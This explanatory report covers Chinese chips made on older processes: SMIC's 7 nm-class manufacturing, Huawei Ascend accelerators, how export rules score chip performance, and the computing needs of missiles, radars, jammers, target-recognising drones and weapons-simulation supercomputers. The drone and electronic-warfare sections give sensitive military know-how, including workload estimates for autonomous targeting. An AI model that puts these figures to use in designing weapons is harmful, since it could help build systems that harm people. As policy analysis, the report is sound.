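# Chinese-made AI chips on older processes: their military and specialised uses, and China's access to AI computing power

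## What is an older-node AI chip?

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, the operations that make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the most capable ones, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The United States restricts the sale to China of both these chips and the machines that a Chinese factory would need to match TSMC. China's own AI chips, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known, therefore come from manufacturing processes several years behind TSMC's best.

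Chinese companies use large AI chips in data centres to train and run language models. Small AI chips go inside devices such as cameras and drones. The Chinese military has uses for both kinds. One dispute is over which weapons and other systems can run on older chips. The other is over how much a shortage of better chips holds back the laboratories that build China's leading AI models, and whether military demand makes that shortage worse.

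### Nodes, and what counts as old

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means that more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit in the same area. People who call Chinese chips "lower-node" mean that they are less advanced, even though their nanometre numbers are larger, so a 28 nm chip is "lower" than a 7 nm chip. To avoid confusion, this report uses "older-node" for any chip made on a process less advanced than TSMC's current best.

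The nanometre number used to describe a chip process is now a label. Engineers class the newest process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, as 7 nm, but its most closely spaced wires repeat every 32.5 nm and its transistor gates every 57 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report these measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, after cutting open a Huawei phone processor with colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

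China's older-node chips fall into two groups with very different supply. Mature-node chips are made on processes of 28 nm or larger, which Chinese factories run in volume. Domestic advanced-node chips, including Huawei's current Ascend chips, are made on Chinese production lines at 14 nm down to 7 nm class, where capacity is scarce. China can therefore have plenty of 28 nm chips for some purpose but too few 7 nm ones. US law sets the threshold for "advanced" at about the same point. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of regulations, manufacturers must presume that certain logic chips at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below are restricted AI chips until someone shows otherwise.

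A chip designed by a Chinese company may still come from a foreign factory. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and Taiwan's TSMC made the processors for both, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another firm, Sophgo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown that found TSMC processor silicon and South Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. The 910C's performance is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Its successor, the Ascend 950, should be better evidence, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely far more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for it.

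### Printing fine patterns without the best machines

Factories build chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then carve the pattern into the material underneath. The light's wavelength limits how close together the lines can be. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML makes all complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government reportedly agreed with Washington in early 2020 to keep them out of China.

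SMIC does own DUV machines, and it makes features finer than they can print in a single exposure by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In double patterning, the factory prints a set of widely spaced lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood, which halves the spacing. Quadruple patterning repeats these steps on the walls, reducing the spacing to a quarter of the original. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses quadruple patterning to form the upright fins of its transistors, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with a spacing of about 32 nm. The lowest layer of wiring, at 32.5 nm, also needs quadruple patterning, while the next two, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. TSMC's N6, a process of similar density that does use EUV, has more widely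 spaced wiring in its lowest layer, at about 40 nm, so double patterning is enough.

Each extra pass adds masks and steps, and every new pattern has to line up with the one before it. Costs rise, output per machine falls, and more chips come out faulty. The method is old. CSIS points out that TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, though EUV improves reliability, speed and scale.

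SMIC could follow partly because early US controls still let it get most of the equipment. A December 2020 rule set a presumption of denial only for licences to export items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and almost nothing is unique to those nodes. People in the industry told CSIS that factories sometimes reuse more than 90% of their tools between 14 nm and 10 nm lines. By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, made on a process it calls N+1. It used a better version, N+2, to make chips for Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone, released in August 2023.

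The current version is N+3, which SMIC uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC publishes no roadmap that would show how advanced N+3 is, but two independent teardowns found that it is a 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed it as an evolution of 7 nm, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7 nm. Some observers had taken the Kirin for a 5 nm chip, and sources that already place SMIC at "5 nm class" overstate its progress. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further step, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with DUV machines alone, though at greater cost and with less margin for error than the step to N+3.

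Transistor density is the clearest measure of the gap. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin generation of AI chips, reaches about 224 million by Epoch AI's figures, so Nvidia can fit roughly twice as many transistors as Huawei on the same area of silicon. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

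Density also understates older-node chips' disadvantage in energy efficiency. In the phone comparison, Apple's low-power core delivered 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt to Huawei's 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to the manufacturing process and partly to Huawei's core designs.

### The parts of an accelerator

The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, is a single die (one piece of patterned silicon) of about 140 square millimetres, with ordinary phone memory stacked above it. Such a chip draws perhaps 10 watts. An accelerator, the kind of AI chip used in data centres, draws hundreds of watts and is an assembly of several components.

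An AI chip's logic dies do the arithmetic. A lithography machine cannot print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power place several dies side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them, in stacks of memory dies that hold the model's data and feed it to the logic. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries the thousands of tiny connections between them. Packaging joins these parts into one working unit. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, combines two very large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because smaller ones are less likely to contain a defect.

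Accelerators also need links to one another because large models do not fit on one chip. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips in a rack, where each can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips at about 0.4 terabytes per second each. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

An older node handicaps some of these parts more than others. It directly limits the logic dies, while HBM comes from different factories that have their own difficulties. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and Epoch AI judges that Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in large networked systems.

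### Embedded use, inference and training

How much these limits matter depends on the chip's job. An embedded chip in a camera or drone runs a small, already trained model on data from the device's own sensors. It has to run on the device's battery and stay cool without a data centre's cooling system. It seldom needs HBM or fast links to other chips. Even a flagship phone processor like the Kirin has no silicon interposer because, as Ahmad and Wagner note, its memory traffic does not need one. The older node still reduces battery life and the size of model the chip can run, but the designer can often choose a smaller model or accept a slower one.

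Running a trained model is called inference. For a large language model, it has two stages that strain different parts of the chip. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

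Suppose those parameters fill 100 gigabytes. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second needs 62.5 milliseconds to read them, so a single user gets at most 16 tokens a second. At 4 terabytes per second, the read takes 25 milliseconds and the limit is 40 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. Serving many users with each read raises total output, but the chip with more bandwidth keeps its advantage as long as memory is the bottleneck.

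Huawei has built this distinction into its products. It pairs the same Ascend 950 logic dies with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has 4. Converge Digest reported that Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. Since HBM is scarce in China, this reserves the best memory for the work that benefits most from it.

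Training sets a model's parameters by running through enormous amounts of data and correcting the parameters a little at each step. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes tens of thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging their results. The chips' arithmetic units sit idle while the data travels. Slow links and faulty chips therefore do more harm in training than in inference, where a small group of chips can serve a user without the rest. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that many Chinese teams divided their chips accordingly, running finished models on Ascend chips and saving their limited Nvidia chips for large training runs.

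### Measuring a chip on paper

US export rules measure an accelerator's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Federal Register is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Datasheets count that as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, so anyone working from a datasheet can simply multiply the printed speed by the bit length of the numbers. The bit length is there because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Without it, a manufacturer could double a chip's apparent power by quoting a shorter format.

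The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 8,000 for both formats (1,000 × 8 and 2,000 × 4). When the formats give different results, the highest counts under the rule.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, which began shipping in 2022, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote, the chip reaches that speed only with "sparsity", a shortcut in which it skips zeros in the data. The rule counts operations without this shortcut, so the relevant figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

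Researchers usually express the total computing power of a company or country in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979, so a 950DT counts as about half an H100. The older 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. The table applies both measures to Huawei's recent chips. The 910C's speed comes from Blablová and Rahman, and the Ascend memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

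| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,800 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 (16-bit) | 12,000 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |

By either measure, Huawei's newer chip is weaker than its predecessor, which had far more silicon, much of it from TSMC. The two versions of the 950 score the same, although one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other, and bandwidth largely determines decode speed. A US rule of January 2026 caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP for chips that may get case-by-case review for sale to China, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for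 Exports* (2026).

Neither measure accounts for the links between chips or the software that determines how much of a chip's peak speed a real workload uses. This share, called utilisation, varies widely. Epoch AI cites tests of one Nvidia system in which changing only the inference software raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second.

There is little public evidence of how fast Huawei's chips run in practice. In a note to their article, Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second in benchmark trials, out of a theoretical 989, and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C to have about 60% of an H100's performance. They convert this into 593 trillion operations per second, which is 60% of the H100's theoretical speed and roughly 80% of the 910C's own peak. That would make the 910C very efficient. But if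 DeepSeek was comparing the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C managed only 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its peak. Epoch AI's more recent judgement is consistent with the lower estimate. It expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their theoretical performance than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's programming software is much less mature.

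## Which weapons and sensors can run on older-node chips?

Most of the computing inside a weapon is light by the standards of modern AI. Mature-node chips (28 nm or larger) can steer a missile, process echoes in many radars or draw a pilot's map. Recognising a target in camera images takes far more arithmetic. Older chips can handle simple recognition tasks, but harder ones are limited by power and heat, and newer nodes ease those limits.

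Most of a weapon's chips regulate power, read sensors or pass signals along, and few do heavy calculation. Defense Daily's *Hopes High for CHIPS Act to Help Advance U.S. Semiconductors for Defense* reports more than 3,000 chips in an F-35 fighter and more than 250 in a Javelin anti-tank missile. Armed forces rarely publish the workloads of the main processors, but textbook methods give the order of magnitude.

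### Missile guidance

A guided missile has to work out where it is and correct its course. Its computer adds up readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes, merges them with satellite fixes when available, and turns the remaining course error into commands for the fins. It usually merges the measurements with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more reliable ones. A typical filter tracks 15 quantities: position, velocity and orientation in three dimensions, plus the built-in errors of six motion sensors. Each update takes about a dozen multiplications of 15-by-15 matrices, at 6,750 operations each. At 1,000 updates a second, that comes to about 80 million operations a second.

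Processors from the 1990s could manage that. Delay is the tighter limit because each correction has to arrive within about a millisecond, and a simple chip with predictable timing does this better than a fast chip with irregular timing. Heat matters less because the flight lasts only minutes. A 90 nm chip is ample. Many older fighters and weapons use even less capable 16-bit processors, built to a standard that the US military set in 1980, according to Asia Business Daily's *Most Advanced Weapons Used 1980s Semiconductors*.

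Some missiles also carry a camera and compare its view with a stored picture of the target. Sliding a 64-by-64-pixel template across a 256-by-256-pixel image takes about 300 million operations, or 9 billion a second at 30 frames a second. That is over a hundred times the steering workload, but a 28 nm chip can still handle it.

### Radar and electronic warfare

A radar sends out pulses and digitises the faint echoes. Its processor matches the echoes against a copy of the pulse to find the target's distance, then measures small changes from one pulse to the next to find its speed. These steps take very roughly 150 operations per sample. A receiver channel that collects 10 million samples a second needs 1.5 billion operations a second, and a radar with 100 such channels needs 150 billion. The work can be divided by channel, so a designer can spread it over many modest chips. Ships and ground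 stations have the power and cooling for that. A fighter's nose has less of both, so a finer node helps by saving weight and heat, but 28 nm remains workable.

Electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving enemy radars, is harder. A jammer has to monitor a wide band because the enemy could use any frequency in it. At a billion samples a second, one channel can need as much arithmetic as the whole radar in the example. The jammer also has to respond quickly. One technique is to record an incoming pulse and send back a copy, which appears on the enemy's screen as a false target. Every microsecond of delay puts the false target another 150 metres behind the real one.

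Engineers often use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) for this work. Users can reconfigure the circuits of these chips after manufacture, and the chips process a signal as it streams in. Many US defence systems contain FPGAs built to tolerate more heat and radiation, according to CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense*, and the chips' American designers rely on Taiwanese factories for much of the production. A 28 nm FPGA can do a good deal of jamming and signal analysis. A finer node mainly widens the range of frequencies that a device of a given size can cover.

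### Radar's power chips

A radar's range depends heavily on chips that do no computing. A modern phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, using hundreds or thousands of small modules that each transmit and receive. An amplifier chip in each module strengthens weak signals. It needs to withstand high voltage and shed heat well, and gallium nitride does both better than gallium arsenide, the material in many earlier arrays. Packing more transistors into the amplifier would not improve it.

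A radar signal weakens as it spreads, and the echo weakens again on the way back, so range grows only with the fourth root of transmitted power. Doubling the power adds 19% to the range, and multiplying it by five adds about 50%. A faster processor cannot make up for an echo too weak to detect.

China's lag in logic chips is a poor guide to its radars. The gallium nitride amplifiers used in radars commonly have gates 150 to 250 nm long, so a factory can make them without advanced lithography. It doesn't need huge volumes either. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) describes production lines for such materials that typically use small, 6-inch wafers, and counts them as an area where the US military has successfully kept suppliers going.

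In September 2025, on the day of a large military parade in Beijing, the Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences declared China's gallium nitride technology mature. The institute said the technology had let China deploy phased-array radars faster and more widely than the United States, according to Zhang in *China’s ‘silent sanction’ on US semiconductors creates a weapons generation gap*. That comparison is based only on the claim of a state institute. China's advantage in the raw material is clearer, since it has a near-monopoly on gallium production and restricts exports.

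### Cockpit displays and mission computers

The best-documented use of a Chinese processor in Chinese military equipment is in aircraft displays. A cockpit graphics chip draws maps, symbols and video. A high-definition screen refreshed 60 times a second shows 124 million pixels a second, so even 100 operations per pixel would require only about 12 billion operations a second.

Chinese military drones and aircraft once relied partly on the M9, a 2002 graphics chip from the Canadian company ATI, now part of AMD. *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China’s Semiconductor Industry* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes how the Chinese firm Jingjia Microelectronics replaced it with its own chip, the JM5400. Jingjia matched the M9's performance only in 2018, 16 years after the M9's release, but the delay mattered little for use in cockpits.

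The JM5400 is a 65 nm chip that also replaced three later ATI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Vendor Developing PCIe 4.0 GPU With 16GB HBM*. Its 28 nm successor, the JM7200, draws less than 10 watts and performs about as well as a basic Nvidia desktop card that draws 50. Jingjia has also supplied graphics processors for radars. These examples show that the Chinese military has accepted a much older node in exchange for a domestic supplier, but not that Chinese chips run AI in combat aircraft.

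A mission computer combines data from an aircraft's sensors, radios and electronic-warfare equipment. In October 2022 the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post compared the speed of the F-35's core processor with that of an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, made at 90 nm. This comparison does not establish the node of the F-35's own chips. The United States has since begun fitting the aircraft with a much faster processor, so 2004 performance may not remain sufficient.

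### Why armed forces keep old chips

Weapons take years to develop and then serve for decades. Changing a processor means retesting the weapon and often rewriting software that engineers have already proved safe. Song Zhongping, a military commentator and former instructor in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), told the South China Morning Post that developers therefore tend to pick highly stable chips from earlier generations.

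Harsh conditions also favour older-node chips. A weapon's electronics have to survive heat, cold, vibration and interference, as well as radiation at high altitude, in space or near a nuclear explosion. A passing particle can flip a stored bit, but larger transistors generally resist this better because they hold more charge. Carmakers face similar problems with temperature and vibration, and older-generation chips make up 95% of the US car industry's chip consumption, according to CSIS's *The Strategic Importance of Legacy Chips*.

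Chips are also far cheaper to design for older nodes. According to the National Academies, developing a leading-edge consumer chip can cost up to a billion dollars, while even 100,000 units is a large military order. Spread over that many chips, a billion dollars comes to $10,000 each before manufacturing costs.

Security requirements for chip supply can also force a military to use older technology. The US Defense Department set up the Trusted Foundry programme to get chips from vetted domestic factories. Around 2018, the programme's most advanced process was 90 nm, so the department could not have built a competitive AI chip under its own security rules. The National Academies concluded that the department cannot get the highest level of trust and the most advanced technology in the same chip as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing.

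China has a similar motive for using domestic chips, since a foreign government could cut off its supply of imported ones. Its military spends little on chips compared with the more than $300 billion of them that China imports each year. DigiChina projected that PLA spending on semiconductors would peak at $853 million. In the same article, DigiChina also put chips at 2% of China's military spending, which would be more than $4 billion but still under 2% of imports.

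Old chips become hard to source when commercial factories stop making them. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) describes US defence suppliers buying discontinued parts on secondary markets, where counterfeits circulate. China is better placed at older nodes. A forecast in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* showed its share of world capacity at 28 nm and above rising from 29% to 33% by 2027.

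### Drones that recognise targets

Many drones need little computing because a human steers them over a video link. Jamming can cut that link, so makers add a chip that recognises the target and guides the drone over the last stretch. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target, may use the same technique to search for targets.

The chip runs a detector, a small neural network that marks objects in each video frame. If the detector needs 30 billion operations a frame and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, the chip must perform 900 billion operations a second, or about 1 trillion. That is six times what the radar in the earlier example needs and more than 10,000 times what the missile's steering computer needs.

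Huawei's Ascend 310, an embedded AI chip from 2018, has more than enough capacity for this. CDRinfo, a technology news site, lists it at 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second and no more than 8 watts. Huawei sells it on a module about half the size of a credit card. The module's data sheet, Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution* (2021), lists a weight of 30 grams, a top speed of 22 trillion operations a second and a typical power draw of 5.5 or 8 watts, depending on memory. The module works from −25°C to +80°C. Huawei lists drones among its uses but doesn't mention military ones. Drawing 8 watts, the module would use 4 watt-hours in a half-hour flight, a small part of most drones' battery capacity.

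If the Ascend 310 achieved 30% of its rated 16 trillion operations per second in practice, it would perform 4.8 trillion. It would then process a frame in about 6 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 40 metres a second would travel about 25 centimetres. Neither speed nor delay is a problem at this level, but the load climbs quickly with sharper images and more cameras, because the arithmetic for this kind of network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

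| Task at 30 frames a second | Trillion operations per second | Share of the Ascend 310's rated 16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, 30 billion operations a frame | 0.9 | 6% |
| One camera with four times the pixels | 3.6 | 23% |
| Four of the sharper cameras | 14.4 | 90% |

At 30% utilisation, one Ascend 310 can handle the sharper camera, but four such cameras would need three chips and 24 watts. A large drone can supply that easily, but on a small drone it shortens the flight and adds heat that the airframe has to shed.

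A 28 nm chip could also run the one-camera detector. Google's first AI accelerator, a 28 nm design that entered its data centres in 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second within 75 watts, or about 1.2 trillion per watt, compared with 2 trillion per watt for the Ascend 310. A purpose-built 28 nm chip about as efficient as Google's could therefore run the detector on about 2.5 watts, assuming the same 30% utilisation. Processing video from four sharper cameras would take about 40 watts.

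Simple recognition from one camera does not need a 7 nm class chip. There is no sharp threshold above that, but the case for 7 nm becomes strong when a small aircraft has to process data from several high-resolution sensors at once, or run a much larger model, on perhaps 10 or 15 watts. The US military has the same problem, and the National Academies call lower energy per computation "critical" for putting more intelligence into munitions and drones. Their *Why experts are calling for a new strategy* gives vision processing inside pilots' augmented-reality headsets as another demanding case.

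The Ascend 310, however, is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make. TechInsights writes that sanctions prevent Huawei from acquiring the chip from TSMC, which implies that TSMC made it. *What Makes Huawei's Ascend 310 AI Chip Stand Out?*, a blog post by Architects' Tech Alliance, gives the process as "12 nm FFC", the name of a TSMC process. The post is a weak source, but its account is consistent with TechInsights'. To match the chip's node in China, Huawei would need one of the country's scarce production lines at 14 nm or finer. The alternative is a 28 nm design that draws more power for the same work.

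### What drones in Ukraine contain

Russia's military uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small civilian AI computer, for this job. Ukrainian specialists have found it in the wreckage of four types of Russian weapon. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the Molniya and V2U drones, a version of the Shahed-136 attack drone, and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile.

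The Molniya shows most clearly what the module does. Russian forces tested AI-equipped versions over the city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. On 6 July, one flew towards a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists concluded that the operators had chosen the area or general target, and that the drone picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks, without human confirmation. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the system's object-recognition software was unencrypted, which allowed the specialists to examine it closely. They found stored images of the terrain and a model trained to recognise categories of object, including petrol station equipment.

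In the Shahed, the module compares objects in the camera's view with preloaded models to guide the final dive or choose a target. The V2U has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and carries up to 3.5 kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence service said it can search for and select targets on its own (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). There is less evidence about the cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) identifies the module and says only that it may indicate the use of AI.

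All these findings come from one side in the war, but a physical part is harder to dispute than a claim about how a weapon behaves. The findings suggest that target recognition runs on a cheap computer that draws little power. Samsung makes the Orin chip on an 8 nm process. At launch, Nvidia rated the Orin range at 20 trillion to 275 trillion operations a second. Those ratings include a sparsity shortcut that roughly doubles a chip's figures. Without the shortcut, the smallest modules are no faster than Huawei's Ascend 310.

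The wreckage does not show that a drone needs an 8 nm chip, because designers buy a finished module with good software and may use only a fraction of its speed. Jetson is also easy to get because Washington restricts exports of data-centre AI accelerators but not of hardware that can run AI models locally (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*).

In the wreckage of Russian drones, Chinese companies appear mainly as suppliers of parts other than AI processors. The V2U's computer is a Chinese-made Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia module. The jet-powered Geran-4 carries a Chinese camera, but American companies made more than three quarters of the components in its onboard computer, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026). Russia has close access to Chinese electronics and still picked an American AI processor, even inside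 a Chinese-made computer, though the PLA may choose differently for its own drones.

### The claim about 45 nm and 28 nm chips

Analysts often say that Chinese weapons run mainly on 45 nm and 28 nm chips. The figures come from Zhou Chenming, a researcher at Yuan Wang, a military think tank in Beijing. In October 2023, just after Washington tightened its chip controls, Zhou said that the PLA's active weapons were "predominantly supported by regular 45-nm and 28-nm chips" and did not need Nvidia's A100 or H100. The South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* reported the remark but gave no parts list, survey or other data to support it. Zhou was also arguing that the new controls would do little harm, a conclusion that suits Beijing.

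Other evidence supports this but does not confirm the exact figures. The JM5400 display chip is made at 65 nm, an older process than those in Zhou's range, and its successor is made at 28 nm. DigiChina reports that military and civilian vehicles use 28 nm and 40 nm chips, which SMIC can produce. Paul Triolo, a former US government analyst, told the South China Morning Post that "most of the basic military systems" use mature-node chips. Harjani, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agrees that most existing military uses do not depend on chips below 10 nm, but makes an exception for AI.

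PLA purchasing records support that exception. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips. Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The sample is small and old, and it provides little information about which chips went into weapons. Still, it shows that the military was buying processors well outside Zhou's description.

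Zhou's claim is therefore plausible for most electronics in weapons already in service, though nobody has published the inventory that would prove it. It is less reliable for the next generation, because designers chose the chips in today's weapons years ago, before small neural networks became common in drones. Federico Mantellassi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the South China Morning Post that more advanced chips would make autonomous weapons more accurate and capable. Chengheng Micro, a subsidiary of Jingjia, the supplier of the PLA's cockpit graphics chips, is developing low-power AI chips for uses that include target recognition, according to GMT8 Press' *The JM11 series products are in the stage of promotion and application* (2025).

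## Which other specialised systems use Chinese older-node chips?

Designing a missile can require a supercomputer, even though the missile needs little computing in flight. China has built supercomputers with its own processors, made on nodes as old as 28 nm. Its satellites, surveillance systems, factories and cars also run AI models, and older-node chips are suited to much of that work. Few owners of these systems publish parts lists, so the chips' node is sometimes an estimate.

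### Supercomputers

A supercomputer joins thousands of processors through a fast network to work on one problem. The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks these machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The fastest reach exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second.

Two of China's three main supercomputer lines come from military institutions. A PLA computing institute in Wuxi developed the Sunway TaihuLight, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology builds the Tianhe machines. The third, LineShine, belongs to the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. It ranked first in June 2026 and again in November, according to TOP500 (2026).

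| Machine | Processor node | Peak 64-bit speed (exaflops) | Linpack result (exaflops) | HBM per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 28 nm | 0.125 | 0.093 | None |
| Sunway OceanLight | 14 nm | 1.5 | Not on the list | None |
| Tianhe-3 | Unconfirmed, 14 to 7 nm | 1.6 | Not on the list | None |
| LineShine | Unconfirmed, probably 7 nm class | 2.7 | 2.198 | 32 GB |

The process nodes for the Sunway chips come from The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, which links both chips to SMIC. China never submitted OceanLight or Tianhe-3 to the TOP500, so their peak speeds come from scientists who used them, including Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*. Tom's Hardware reported that Tianhe-3 might reach 1.57 exaflops on Linpack, but that would be 98% of its peak, which is implausible given that LineShine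 reached 80%. At 80%, Tianhe-3 would reach about 1.3 exaflops.

LineShine's process node is also inferred. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the process and manufacturer "are not stated". Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* points to SMIC's 7 nm class process by elimination.

A fast supercomputer can use older-node chips, but it needs more electricity for the same performance. TaihuLight used about 41,000 processors and 15 megawatts. LineShine has about a tenth more processors and draws 42 megawatts, but it is 24 times as fast on Linpack. A machine with TaihuLight's efficiency would need about 360 megawatts to match it. Better chip design accounts for part of the efficiency gain, and finer transistors for much of the rest.

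### Simulating missiles and warheads

A program simulates a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, by dividing the surrounding air into cells. It calculates the pressure, temperature and speed in each cell from the neighbouring cells, and repeats this for each tiny step in time. At these speeds the air gets hot enough for its molecules to break apart, so the program must also model the resulting chemical reactions. A warhead simulation tracks shock waves, radiation and nuclear reactions in a similar way. China has not carried out a nuclear test since 1996, which makes such simulations more valuable.

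Former US officials and Western analysts told The Washington Post that a supercomputer at a military facility in southwest China was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles (*China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology*, 2021). Phytium, a Chinese company, designed its processors, but a factory in Taiwan made them. The case therefore shows demand for this kind of computing, but doesn't show that Chinese factories could make the chips for it.

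The evidence about Sunway machines is less specific. In April 2021 the US government restricted exports to Phytium, two companies or design centres linked to Sunway, and four national supercomputing centres. The four included Wuxi, the home of OceanLight, and Shenzhen, which now houses LineShine. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) accuses the group of helping to build supercomputers for the military, its modernisation "and/or" programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, but does not link particular machines to particular weapons. LineShine's published work includes a 10-billion-cell simulation of the airflow around an entire aircraft, which uses mathematics related to weapons work but is not evidence of it.

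Chinese weapons scientists have also wanted more computing power than domestic machines gave them. Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* reported that Ye Youda, a hypersonics researcher in Mianyang, complained that a supercomputer on his project was a tenth as fast as its American counterpart. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* cites procurement records showing that China's top nuclear weapons institute has repeatedly bought American graphics processors since 2020.

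### Why a fast simulator can be slow at AI

Simulations need high precision because tiny changes add up over millions of steps. Suppose a cell in a simulation's grid is at 1,000 degrees and warms by 0.1 degrees in each step. Near 1,000, the standard 16-bit number format can store only multiples of 0.5, so the computer rounds 1,000.1 back to 1,000 and the cell never warms. A 64-bit number avoids this problem because it holds about 16 significant digits.

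AI training can use less precise arithmetic. Each correction to the model is already a rough estimate from a small sample of the data, so a little rounding does limited harm. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the parameters so that small corrections are not lost to rounding the way the warming was.

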